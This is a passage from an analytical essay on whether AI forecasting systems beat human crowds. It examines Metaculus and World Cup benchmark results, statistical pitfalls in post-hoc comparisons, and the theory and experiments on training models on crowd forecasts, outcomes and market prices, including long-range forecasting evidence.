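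Metaculus warns readers not to put much weight on these differences, and a rough calculation supports this. If scores varied as much within each format as they did overall, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points for yes-or-no questions, 8 for numeric ones and 14 for multiple choice, so all three ranges would include zero. A single question could explain nearly the whole multiple-choice deficit. If the bots gave the right answer a 20% probability and the Pros gave it 31%, the bots would lose 44 points on that question, and they lost only about 45 in total across all nine multiple-choice questions.

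Processing a model's answers after it gives them can also help more on some question formats than on others. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple formula for correcting overconfidence or underconfidence improved earlier bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions but only 0.005 on multiple choice. Some of the bots' weakness on yes-or-no questions may therefore have been easy to fix.

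Good Judgment considers ForecastBench's lack of other formats a limitation, because most of Good Judgment's clients want probabilities for several outcomes or for a continuous quantity. That is a good reason to test those formats. But the spring results give little reason to expect people to do better on continuous quantities, since numeric questions were the only format where the bots were ahead.

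### Close contests

The 2026 football World Cup provided 104 similar contests, all with betting odds. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026), four leading models searched the web and gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss about a day before each match. The paper's Brier score, where lower is better, adds the squared errors for all three results, so assigning each a probability of one third would score 0.667. The betting odds scored 0.469 and the models scored between 0.471 and 0.483.

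No model beat the odds, but the best almost matched them. This isn't surprising, because the models could look up the odds, and their probabilities followed them very closely.

The four models favoured the same result in 96 of the 104 matches. In each of the other eight, one model disagreed with the rest, but the odds were so close to even that changing a probability by a few points was enough to change the favourite. The disagreement therefore doesn't mean that a model had found something the others had missed. Claude bet against the market's favourite in 58% of its bets and lost 24% of the money it staked on them.

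In *WORLDCUP ARENA*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) asked six models to pick a single result for each match. The models were right 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 64.4% for always picking the bookmaker's favourite. Their accuracy was 86.5% in the round of 32 but only 8.3% in the semi-finals, when they had the most information about the teams. Wang and colleagues conclude that accuracy depends on how lopsided a match is, not on how much is known about it.

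That is probably true, but it doesn't show that close contests favour the bookmaker over the model. There were only two semi-finals, and the favourite lost or drew both. Over the last 16 matches of the tournament, the models averaged 6.3 correct picks and the favourites won 8, a difference of less than two matches. Over the 88 matches before that, the models were ahead by about one correct pick.

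Wang and colleagues also criticise the models for picking too few draws, between 8 and 14 when 27 occurred. But a draw is rarely the most likely result of a match, so even a forecaster with accurate probabilities would pick very few. A better test is to compare the probability the models gave to draws with how often draws occurred. In Ding and colleagues' study, the models gave draws an average probability of 23% to 24%, and 26% of the matches were draws.

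Close contests also make it harder to detect a better forecaster. Suppose two forecasters give an event probabilities of f and g, and the best available probability is p. The difference between their Brier scores then has a standard deviation of

2 × |f − g| × √(p(1 − p))

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is largest when its probability, p, is 50%. For the same forecasting errors, a researcher would need about five times as many questions to detect a difference in accuracy between the model and the crowd when p is 50% as when it is 95%.

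Sport is an extreme case because its organisers try to keep results uncertain. As Astral Codex Ten points out, leagues use salary caps and drafts to make teams more equal, since few people would watch a sport with predictable winners. Evenly matched teams leave little for a better forecaster to discover. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on all 104 World Cup matches and found that access to web search improved their Brier scores by only 0.023.

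Wang and colleagues' models did much better on questions about the tournament as a whole, each picking at least 10 of the 12 group winners. This doesn't show that such questions favour models over crowds, because there was no bookmaker's forecast to compare the models' picks with, and some groups have an obvious favourite.

### Topics

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* breaks its Polymarket results down by topic. The four Claude models scored between 0.123 and 0.166 on weather questions and between 0.195 and 0.208 on sports, where lower is better. Without market prices for comparison, these scores can't show whether models or people forecast a topic better. The hardest topics also differed between models. Geopolitics, with only 34 questions, was the best topic for Claude Opus 4.1, with a score of 0.102, and the worst for the newer Opus 4.6, with 0.229.

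An older study did compare a system with a crowd on each topic. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system on GPT-4 that searched for news, summarised the articles and averaged six forecasts. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms and markets. The crowd did better on every topic they listed:

| Topic | System's Brier score | Crowd's Brier score | Crowd's lead |
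|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.175 | 0.171 | 0.004 |
| Healthcare and biology | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.011 |
| Politics and governance | 0.172 | 0.145 | 0.027 |
| Science and technology | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.029 |
| Education and research | 0.163 | 0.129 | 0.034 |
| Security and defence | 0.174 | 0.129 | 0.045 |
| Economics and business | 0.198 | 0.147 | 0.051 |
| Arts and recreation | 0.221 | 0.146 | 0.075 |

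The near-tie on sports fits the World Cup results. The large gap on economics is a poor guide to current systems. Economics was one of the system's weakest topics in 2024, but it is now one of AI's strongest if Scott Alexander is right that the best bots are slightly ahead in finance. Halawi and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions about topics, because the samples are small.

### Conditions chosen after seeing the results

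Overall, Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 and the crowd scored 0.149. Using a validation set of 840 questions set aside for tuning the system, the researchers found that it beat the crowd when the crowd was unsure, when the system forecast early in a question's life, and when it found plenty of relevant articles.

Under the same conditions, the system did worse against the crowd on the 914 test questions than on the validation set. When the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the system scored 0.199 to the crowd's 0.246 on the validation set (lower is better), but 0.238 to 0.240 on the test set, so about 96% of its lead disappeared. Under the other two conditions, the system led on the validation set but the crowd led on the test set. The crowd scored 0.162 to the system's 0.186 on early forecasts, and 0.142 to 0.175 when the system had at least five relevant articles.

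When all three conditions held, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Halawi and colleagues say the system beat the crowd "significantly", by more than 1.5 standard errors, but the usual threshold is about two. They acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small, because the calculation treats several forecasts on the same question as independent. Only 22% of the forecasts met these conditions, and even the system did barely better on them than answering 50% to everything.

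Choosing conditions after seeing the results makes a system look better than it is. Suppose a system is exactly as good as its crowd on every kind of question, and a researcher divides 1,000 questions into ten groups of 100. If the difference between the two Brier scores has a standard deviation of 0.1 from question to question, the system's lead in the group where it does best will average about 0.015 by chance alone. That is three times Cassi's lead over superforecasters on market questions.

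Halawi and colleagues rightly tested the conditions on new questions, and most of the advantage vanished. Selection may not explain all of the drop, however. Polymarket and Manifold supplied 47% of the validation questions but 65% of the test questions, so the crowds were different. The system's main model may also have seen some of the validation answers, because its training data ran into 2023 and those questions had all resolved before June of that year. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* warns about this kind of leak.

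If a model and a crowd are equally good overall but have different information, the model will tend to do better on questions where the crowd is unsure. When the crowd says 50%, it has usually found little evidence either way, while the model may have found some. The crowd will likewise tend to do better where the model's forecast is 50%, so beating an unsure crowd doesn't make a model the better forecaster in general. A developer could still select questions this way, because the crowd's forecast is available before training, but a lead of 0.002 is too small to justify it.

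News of the study often left out these details. FutureSearch complained in *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* that Halawi and colleagues, among others, had not communicated their results carefully enough and had misled the public. FutureSearch disclosed a conflict of interest, because simple systems with superhuman accuracy would make much of its work obsolete. The complaint is only partly fair to Halawi and colleagues. Their title claims only that they were approaching human level, but their abstract says the system surpasses the crowd "in some settings" without saying how narrow those settings were.

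### Questions about AI progress

People and models have tended to make the same mistake on questions about AI itself. Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. He gives the example of early summer 2026, when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem (a famous mathematics problem with a million-dollar prize) that year.

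Forecasts about AI forecasters seem to fit this pattern. The median superforecaster predicted that AI would win on ForecastBench in 2028, and the forecast chance of a bot winning the summer Metaculus Cup was 15%. Both now look too cautious, although parity on the benchmark is not a clear win.

Some experts told Alexander that there may be no special problem. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so if progress is faster than expected, many forecasts will be too low at once. Twenty forecasts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only about as much evidence as two independent ones. On this view, forecasters have been wrong about one thing since 2022, the pace of AI progress, and their next forecasts could just as easily be too high.

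Others think the usual forecasting method fails for AI. Good forecasters normally start from a historical base rate and adjust it slightly. In AI, people who reasoned from a big idea, such as the tendency of models to improve predictably with more computing power, may have done better. If this is right, the error will continue. It would also help explain why bots make the same error, since Metaculus's standard prompt includes an instruction to put extra weight on the status quo.

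When the crowd and the model are wrong in the same direction, combining their forecasts can't remove the error. Suppose the best available probability is 30%, the crowd says 5% and the model says 10%. The model's forecast is better, but any weighted average of the two lies between 5% and 10%. Training the model on the crowd's forecast would pull it down towards 5%. Pushing either forecast further from 50%, which improved the Bridgewater system's score on ordinary questions, would make that forecast worse. Comparing the two forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem, because they nearly agree.

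Telling the model about the problem doesn't seem to help much. Researchers at FRI told Alexander that a model prompted to assume fast AI progress raises its probabilities on every question about AI without really working out the implications. Outcome labels could correct the error on questions that resolve soon, but if the experts who think the errors come from a single shared mistake are right, even a large set of recent outcomes would contain only a few independent lessons.

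The table shows who leads on each kind of question, using the most recent evidence for each.

| Kind of question | Leader | Date of evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset questions | AI systems | July 2026 | Moderate, because the human forecasts date from 2024 |
| Market questions | Too close to call; superforecasters led in April | July and August 2026 | Low, with only 57 resolved questions for the superforecasters |
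| Yes-or-no questions in the Metaculus matches | Pros, slightly | Spring 2026 | Low, with 63 questions |
| Multiple-choice questions | Pros | Spring 2026 | Very low, with 9 questions |
| Numeric questions | Bots | Spring 2026 | Very low, with 21 questions |
| Football matches | Betting odds, by almost nothing | June and July 2026 | High that no model tested had a large lead |
| Questions on which the crowd is unsure | About level | 2024, with GPT-4 | Very low for current models |
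| AI progress | Neither; both forecast too little | Summer 2026 | Moderate that both were too low, low that they still are |

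## Whether training on crowd forecasts can beat the crowd

A model trained on crowd forecasts also trains on the crowd's mistakes, so it can be more accurate than the crowd only if it avoids learning some of them. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many questions, but mistakes the crowd makes consistently are much harder to avoid because nothing in the labels shows that they are mistakes.

### Random mistakes and shared ones

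Averaging reduces the noise in outcome labels but, as the population example showed, doesn't remove a bias that the crowd labels share. Suppose the best available probability is 30% for each of n similar questions, and the crowd always forecasts 40%. A model that gives all n questions the same answer learns the average of their labels. The expected squared error of that average is 0.21/n for outcomes and 0.01 for crowd forecasts, so outcomes are the better labels when there are more than 21 questions.

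If the crowd instead misses by ten points in either direction at random, the error of its average label shrinks too, to 0.01/n. Outcomes then never catch up, and one crowd label is worth 21 outcomes however many questions there are. Real crowds probably make both kinds of mistake. If the crowd has a shared bias of b and random errors with a variance of v, outcomes overtake it after

n = (0.21 − v) / b²

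similar questions. With a shared bias of five points and a variance of 0.0075, the crowd's total squared error is still 0.01, but outcomes now need 81 similar questions to overtake it. The crowd's Brier score can't distinguish this crowd from one that is always ten points too high, because it depends only on the total.

Even 21 similar questions may be hard to find. Lee and colleagues give the example of US presidential elections, which happen every four years, so 21 of them span 80 years. Elections in other countries provide more examples, but each has its own context.

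Lee and colleagues also consider using a later market price as the label. Suppose a spacecraft has a test in February and a launch in March. The test has a 50% chance of success, and the launch has a 60% chance of success if the test succeeds and 20% if it fails. In December, the best forecast for the launch is 40%. After the test, an accurate market price will be 60% or 20%. As a label for the December question, that price has a mean squared error of 0.04 relative to the 40% forecast, compared with 0.24 for the outcome. If the December crowd was always ten points too high, a model trained on later prices would become more accurate than the crowd after four similar questions, while one trained on outcomes would need 24.

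Levy tested the effect of random labels on school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75, using three copies of a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. One copy was trained on the correct answers. Another was trained on random labels of 0 or 100. For example, if the answer was 40, the label was 100 with a probability of 40% and 0 otherwise. The third was rewarded only for formatting its answers correctly. The copy trained on correct answers got about 75% of the problems right, and the one rewarded for formatting got about 67.5%. The copy trained on random labels averaged about 65% after 512 problems, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points between runs.

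Levy concludes that the noise was actively harmful. The evidence for that is weak, because 65% is only one standard deviation below the result for formatting alone, but the random labels were clearly much less useful than the correct ones. The correct answers in this experiment stand in for perfect probabilities, which no crowd can supply. The experiment therefore shows how much noise in outcome labels hurts training, but not how much bias in crowd labels does.

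### When the student must beat the crowd

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) gives conditions under which a student is certain to do at least as well as its supervisor. The proof uses squared error, so it applies to the part of the Brier score that reflects skill.

Let t be the best available probabilities for a set of questions, c the crowd's forecasts and s the student's. Let d(c, t) be the average squared difference between c and t, and likewise for the other pairs. Training selects the set of forecasts closest to c among those the student could learn. The proof assumes that t is one of the sets the student could learn. It also assumes convexity, which means that if the student could learn either of two sets of forecasts, it could also learn any weighted average of them.

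Writing c − t as (c − s) + (s − t) and squaring it gives

d(c, t) = d(c, s) + d(s, t) + 2 × average of (c − s)(s − t)

The main step is to show that the last term can't be negative. Imagine moving the student's forecasts a small fraction λ of the way from s to t. By convexity, the student could have learned these forecasts too. But s was already as close to c as possible, so the move can't bring the student closer to the crowd. The squared distance between them changes by

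2λ × average of (c − s)(s − t) + λ² × d(s, t)

and this change can't be negative. When λ is tiny, the second part is negligible next to the first, so the average of (c − s)(s − t) can't be negative either. Dropping it from the earlier equation and rearranging leaves

d(s, t) ≤ d(c, t) − d(s, c)

The student's error is therefore at most the crowd's error minus the squared disagreement between student and crowd. If the crowd's error is 0.010 and the squared disagreement is 0.004, the student's error is at most 0.006.

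Suppose the best probability is 30% on every question of some kind. The crowd says 44% on half of them and 32% on the other half, and a student model trained on those forecasts has no input that distinguishes the two halves. It therefore gives every question the crowd's average, 38%. Measured against the best probability, the crowd's mean squared error is 0.0100 and the student's is 0.0064. The mean squared difference between the student and the crowd is 0.0036. The student has removed the crowd's random error but kept the eight-point bias shared across the questions.

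Developers often train forecasting models with logarithmic scores instead of squared error. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to a family of measures that includes cross-entropy, a logarithmic score. It also relaxes the convexity assumption by letting the student combine several models, which adds an error term that shrinks to zero as the number of models grows.

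### When the student learns the mistakes

The guarantee is much weaker if the student can predict the crowd's mistakes. Suppose the crowd says 44% when an event has been in the news and 32% when it hasn't, although the best probability is 30% in both cases. A student that learns this pattern will reproduce both forecasts. The disagreement between student and crowd is then zero, and so is the improvement. The theorem still holds, but it only guarantees that the student is no worse than the crowd.

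This is a serious problem for large language models, because they can learn subtle patterns in how people forecast. A more capable student could even improve on its crowd less than a simpler one that can only learn the average. Charikar and colleagues note that in the original OpenAI experiments, the student improved when the training objective included terms that reduced its agreement with the supervisor.

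The guarantee can also disappear if the student can't quite learn the best probabilities. Suppose its best attainable forecasts typically miss them by one percentage point. In the example above, the allowance for this error in Charikar and colleagues' proof is about 0.0040, which is more than the 0.0036 the student gained, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the student beats the crowd, though it still might.

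A further difficulty is that convexity isn't guaranteed when developers retrain a whole model, as Levy did. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that it holds when they retrain only the last linear layer, which is a common method. Charikar and colleagues tried three kinds of non-convex student on artificial data, including one whose outputs were limited to between 0 and 1, as probabilities are. The improvement over the teacher still closely followed the disagreement with it.

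The predicted maximum for the student's error fit real data less closely. In one test, eight small supervisor models each labelled data for a larger student model that predicted how readily molecules dissolve in fat. In all eight cases, the student's error exceeded the predicted maximum, which is the supervisor's error minus the disagreement between the two models. With the largest supervisor, the student's error was 1.07, compared with a predicted maximum of 0.90. Even so, the supervisor with the lowest predicted maximum produced the best student.

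A developer could choose between crowds in a similar way. They would train one student on each crowd's forecasts, subtract the student's disagreement with that crowd from the crowd's Brier score, and keep the student with the lowest result. But they would need some resolved questions to calculate the Brier scores.

Charikar and colleagues also reversed the roles, using the better model to supply the labels. Disagreement then measured how much accuracy the student had lost. So a developer who knows only that a model disagrees with its crowd by 0.004 can't tell whether the model is better or worse than the crowd.

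A larger model can also be the weaker one. When Charikar and colleagues pretrained both models on much less data, the larger one learned features that were less useful than the smaller one's, and the same reversal appeared. They conclude that researchers should judge a model's strength by the quality of what it has learned.

### Training on market prices

Levy's main experiment is a good test of whether a model can learn to agree with a crowd. Levy trained small Qwen models using Polymarket prices as the labels and short news summaries as the evidence. The score was the negative cross-entropy,

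m × ln(f) + (1 − m) × ln(1 − f)

where m is the market price and f is the model's forecast. Higher is better, and for any given price the best possible score comes from repeating it.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | −0.995 | −0.406 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for comparison | −0.62 | Not trained |

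The smallest Qwen model started far behind Claude and finished ahead of it. But Claude scored only slightly above −0.693, the score a forecaster gets by answering 50% to every question. All the Qwen models began below that score, so some of their improvement probably came from learning not to give extreme answers.

Learning the typical price could explain much of the rest. If the average price in the test was 15%, a forecaster who always answered 15% would score about −0.42, close to what the smallest and largest models scored after training. Levy compares the trained models with Claude but not with a constant answer, so it isn't clear how much the trained models learned about individual questions.

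These scores also can't show that a model beat the market. Suppose the price is 70% but the best available probability is 60%. Repeating the price scores −0.611, while the better forecast scores worse, at −0.632. Levy could test whether a model beat the market by scoring the models' forecasts and the market prices against the outcomes, since some of the markets had deadlines in July 2025. But the test set had only 128 questions, so this comparison would detect only a large difference.

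The comparison with Claude also depended on the length of the summaries, since Claude improved much more with longer ones than the trained models did. Levy suggests that the short summaries limited all the trained models, which would explain why the larger ones didn't do better. That is plausible, but there were only two runs of each size, and both the best and the worst run came from the largest model.

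In one example, a summary suggested that Israel and Iran had already broken a ceasefire in a way that met the market's criteria. The trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market gave 0.6%. Some readers thought this was leakage, because the summary dated from after the market's deadline. Levy replies, in a note added to the second version of the thesis, that the summary and the price came from the same time, so traders had access to the same news. The summary was wrong about what had happened.

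Levy found that eight of the 1,024 summaries across both experiments leaked the market price or a figure close to it. Four of those were in the experiment with short summaries, and Levy calculates that they could change the gap between two models by at most 0.039, averaged over all 512 markets. If all four were among the 128 test questions, the limit would be 0.156, still smaller than the gap of at least 0.2 between the trained models and Claude.

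Levy also regrets not taking the test questions from a later period than the training questions, because related markets could have been in both sets. In Levy's more recent experience, though, this makes no difference.

### Training on outcomes

Levy also tried to train on outcomes, using resolved questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The models could look up old versions of Wikipedia articles, but they ended up answering 50% to every question. Levy attributes this to noise in the outcomes. The comparison with the Polymarket experiment isn't clean, because the questions and research tools also differed.

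Levy's note describes another possible problem, this one in the training method, GRPO. GRPO has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above average more likely. The standard version also divides each answer's lead over the average by the spread of the scores, which can reward overconfidence in forecasts.

Suppose the best probability is 30% and the model answers 20% once and 40% once. If the event doesn't happen, 20% has the better Brier score by 0.12. If it does happen, 40% is better by 0.28. Weighted by how often each result occurs, the two advantages are equal, as they should be for answers equally far from 30%. But dividing by the spread of the scores makes both advantages the same size before they are weighted. Since 20% scores better 70% of the time, training pushes the model towards 20% and then further towards zero.

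Levy believes this weakens the thesis's results on outcome training. But the flaw pushes forecasts towards the extremes, so it doesn't explain why the models settled on 50%. Something else must have caused that, possibly the noise Levy originally suspected.

Two other experiments show that outcome training can work. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had models make two different forecasts for each of about 9,400 Polymarket questions, then trained each model to prefer the reasoning behind the forecast closer to the outcome. In the later *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. They rewarded it with a logarithmic score and used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of the rewards.

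| Trained model | Test questions | Brier score before | Brier score after | Larger model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 2,300 from Polymarket | 0.221 | 0.200 | GPT-4o, 0.196 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | Same | 0.212 | 0.197 | GPT-4o, 0.196 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.247 | 0.179 | Qwen3-235B, 0.211 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 generated from news | 0.243 | 0.198 | Qwen3-235B, 0.226 |

As a control in the first experiment, the researchers trained copies of the models on randomly ranked pairs. This made no difference to DeepSeek, but it improved Phi-4's score from 0.221 to 0.214. About a third of Phi-4's improvement therefore didn't come from the outcomes. The researchers suggest that Phi-4 learned from the news articles, because its original training data was older.

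Ranking forecasts by which was closer to the outcome also favours extreme answers. When the best probability is 30%, an answer of 0% beats any other answer 70% of the time. The results fit this pattern, though the extra confidence helped on balance. After training, DeepSeek had a Brier score below 0.05 on 33% of questions, up from 23%, and a score above 0.5 on 8.5%, up from 7.5%.

Much of the larger improvement in *Future-as-Label*, 0.068 in Brier score, may also have come from adjusting the probabilities, with no better understanding of the events. On the Metaculus questions, the untrained Qwen3-32B's stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 22 points on average, and training halved that gap. The original gap accounted for at least 0.047 of the untrained model's Brier score, because the average of the squared gaps is at least the square of the average gap.

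Neither experiment compares the trained models with the human forecasters on the same questions, although the questions came from a market and a forecasting platform. The experiments show that training on outcomes can improve a model, but not that the improved model is better than a crowd.

### Tuning a prompt towards the crowd

A developer can also use crowd forecasts to choose a model's prompt without retraining it. Wilson at Metaculus tried this in 2025. An automated system tested 25 prompts on 112 open questions, changed and combined the best five, and continued until it had tried 100 prompts. The system scored each prompt by treating the community's forecast as the true probability, so Wilson didn't have to wait for the questions to resolve.

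On 230 other questions, the community would score 38.8 on this measure and always answering 50% would score 0. GPT-4.1 scored 15.0 with Metaculus's standard prompt and 21.5 with the best new prompt. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano improved from −6.4 to 11.7, but DeepSeek-R1 did worse with both of its new prompts. Wilson acknowledges that the score penalises a bot for forecasting better than the community.

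Over about 350 questions in Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament, GPT-4.1 did worse with the tuned prompt than with the standard one, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71. Metaculus published the live results in May 2026.

The penalty for beating the community probably isn't the main reason. Metaculus didn't expect AI systems to overtake its community until about April 2026, so GPT-4.1 was probably still the weaker forecaster. But moving towards a better forecaster doesn't always help. Suppose the best probability is 60%, the community forecasts 70% and the bot forecasts 58%. Moving the bot's forecast to 65% brings it closer to the community's but further from the best probability.

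Metaculus suggests several other explanations, none of which it has tested. Some of the community forecasts may have been out of date when the system used them. A prompt that is good at predicting people's opinions may be worse at predicting events. The tuning questions may not have resembled those in the tournament. The system also ran each prompt only once per question, whereas Metaculus normally combines five answers. A prompt that improves single answers might also make them more alike, so averaging them would help less.

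The difference of about two points could also be luck. A survey of bot makers in that tournament provides a little more evidence. Among the winners, those who evaluated their bots against the community forecast tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.32. But the p-value was 0.08, and there was no such difference between winners and non-winners.

### Combining crowd forecasts with outcomes

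Lee and colleagues argue that a model trained only on market prices will have difficulty surpassing the market. The theorem shows that surpassing it is possible, because the model can leave out the market's random errors. But a market with thousands of traders has already averaged most of those away, and the errors that remain are mostly ones the traders share. A model trained on a small crowd's forecasts has much more room to improve on them.

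For example, in the earlier comparison of crowd sizes, a crowd of three had a squared error of 0.0105, of which 0.0060 was random. A crowd of 100 had an error of 0.0047, of which only about 0.0002 was random. A student that removed all of the random error and none of the rest would have an error of 0.0045 whichever crowd it was trained on. It would be far better than the crowd of three but only slightly better than the crowd of 100.

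Outcomes are useful because they can correct the shared part as well. Lee and colleagues recommend training on both kinds of label. Suppose a developer gives the outcome a weight of w and the crowd forecast a weight of 1 − w. With a best probability of 30%, a shared crowd bias of b and n similar questions, the best weight is

w = b² / (b² + 0.21/n)

If the crowd is always ten points too high, the outcome should get about 5% of the weight with one question and 50% with 21. With 21 questions, the combined label has an expected squared error of 0.005, half that of either label alone. In practice, the developer would have to estimate the bias from resolved questions.

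Halawi and colleagues used both crowd forecasts and outcomes to train their 2024 forecasting system. They had a model produce several forecasts with its reasoning, then chose which ones to train on. As Lee and colleagues describe the rule, a forecast counted as correct if it lay between the crowd's forecast and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the crowd said 60% and the event happened, forecasts between 60% and 75% qualified. The rule excluded forecasts that beat the crowd by a suspiciously large amount.

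The limit is sensible, because a forecast of 99% that turns out to be right may only have been lucky. But the rule still favours overconfidence slightly. Suppose the crowd's 60% forecast is exactly right, and the chosen forecasts fall, on average, in the middle of the permitted range. They then average 67.5% when the event happens and 52.5% when it doesn't, so the average training target is 61.5%. If the right probability is instead 50%, the average target is 60%, the same as the crowd's forecast, so the crowd's error isn't corrected.

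A simple weighted average of the crowd's forecast and the outcome avoids this problem. If the crowd's forecast is 60% and the outcome gets 10% of the weight, the average label is 60% when the crowd is right, 61% when the best probability is 70%, and 59% when it is 50%. The label therefore moves, on average, from the crowd's forecast towards the best probability. Both methods require the outcome, so neither can correct the crowd on a question that is still open.

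### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained a model on human forecasts alone and then tested whether it predicted events better than those humans. Levy trained models on crowd forecasts but didn't score them against outcomes. The two outcome-training experiments did so, but didn't compare their models with a crowd. Wilson changed only the prompt. Halawi and colleagues found their system less accurate overall than a crowd, but they had used outcomes to select its training examples.

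A direct test would need several thousand resolved questions, all opened after the model's original training data ends. For each question, researchers would need the individual human forecasts on a fixed date and the news available that day. They would train one copy of the model on the crowd forecasts and another on the outcomes. As in the experiment with Phi-4 and DeepSeek, they should also train a third copy on shuffled labels to measure how much the model gains just from seeing the questions and the news.

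The researchers would then give all three copies a set of later questions, without showing them any crowd forecasts, and compare their Brier scores with those of the crowd's forecasts from the same day. The results for the copy trained on outcomes would show whether the model could become better than the crowd at all, and those for the copy trained on the crowd would show whether the crowd's forecasts were enough to get it there.

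The test would be worth repeating with crowds of different sizes, drawn at random from the same people. If students improve on their supervisors mainly by averaging out random errors, the smallest crowd's student should improve the most. If the students of small and large crowds improved equally, something other than averaging would have to explain the improvement, such as knowledge that only the model had.

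The small-crowd version also needs far fewer test questions. If the best probability is 30% on every question and a student removes only random errors, an 80% chance of detecting the student's improvement would require about 1,100 questions for a crowd of three and about 37,000 for a crowd of 100.

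## Questions that resolve late or never

Crowd labels are most useful for questions like Tamay's, about whether the world's population will collapse before 2100, because the outcome could take more than seventy years to learn. The same delay keeps anyone from checking whether the crowd or the model forecasts such questions better. Nearly all published comparisons between people and models cover weeks or months. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years away, but Good Judgment points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines.

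Scoring long-range questions as they resolve can also reward the less accurate forecaster. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions about whether something will happen within ten years, and each event has a 10% chance. After a year, about one question has resolved as Yes, and none can have resolved as No. A forecaster who answered 90% to everything has a Brier score of 0.01 on that question, while one who correctly answered 10% has a score of 0.81. The correct forecaster only gets the better score nine years later, when the questions about events that didn't happen resolve as No.

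### Whether a short-range lead carries over

A model that leads on short-range questions may also lead on long-range ones, partly because base rates and wide reading help at any range. The crowd may also be weaker at long range, since Astral Codex Ten notes that gamblers don't want to wait fifty years to be paid. A trader who can earn 4% a year elsewhere has no reason to pay more than about 6 cents for a share that is certain to pay 100 cents in January 2100, unless the market pays interest or the trader expects to sell early. The price could therefore stay at 35 cents even if every trader knew the event was certain.

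However, long-range questions have less relevant data and leave more time for something unprecedented to happen. Warren Hatch, who runs Good Judgment, argues that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data is sparse and conditions are changing. But people also learn only from the past, so he needs evidence that models extrapolate from it badly.

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 language models forecast quantities such as treasury and territory in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer players build rival civilisations. Each model gave a range of possible values, which they scored with a measure that in effect averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. The correlation between general capability and accuracy was 0.67 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, but −0.42 at 210 turns, where the more capable models tended to do worse. Those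 models had projected fast growth further into the future, and were further off when it stopped.

The same reversal appeared in records of measles outbreaks in US states from 1928 to 1962. The correlation was 0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and about −0.4 for forecasts 16 to 20 weeks ahead. In simulated data, the reversal appeared when exponential growth ended in a crash, but not when linear growth did. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices for the late 1980s, it mentioned that a currency reform might end the hyperinflation, but it still followed the trend and gave a median about seven million times too high.

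This is a serious warning about long-range forecasts, but the evidence compares models only with one another, and people may also extrapolate growth too far. The result for 210 turns is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02. In most of the real-world tests, the models weren't told what the numbers measured. When they were told that a series showed COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models did better again, though similar information about hyperinflation made no difference.

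The more capable models also kept their lead on yes-or-no questions about the game. That is reassuring for crowd labels, which are usually single probabilities, but only when the question is about an ordinary threshold. A question about whether an economy will grow tenfold by 2050 concerns the kind of extreme outcome that the more capable models misjudged.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes the Freeciv benchmark in more detail and tests more directly whether a lead carries over. It compares the accuracy of 30 models on the benchmark's yes-or-no questions with their accuracy on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210. Each figure could easily be off by 0.3, so the dip at 150 turns may be due to chance. Still, a model's short-range record seems to predict its long-range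 accuracy to some extent, though less well than it predicts short-range accuracy.

### Twenty-five years of human forecasts

A proper experiment on long-range forecasting would take at least ten years to produce results, so Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looks at old forecasts instead. Many of those are too vague to score. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) uses better data, because Philip Tetlock had asked people for numerical probabilities decades earlier.

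In 1988 and 1997, small groups of forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. The researchers had to wait until 2022 to score the 25-year forecasts from 1997.

Forecasting error grew with time on both topics, but two and a half times faster for borders than for nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other forecasters. Specialists in border disputes did no better than the others, with scores of 0.097 and 0.092 respectively.

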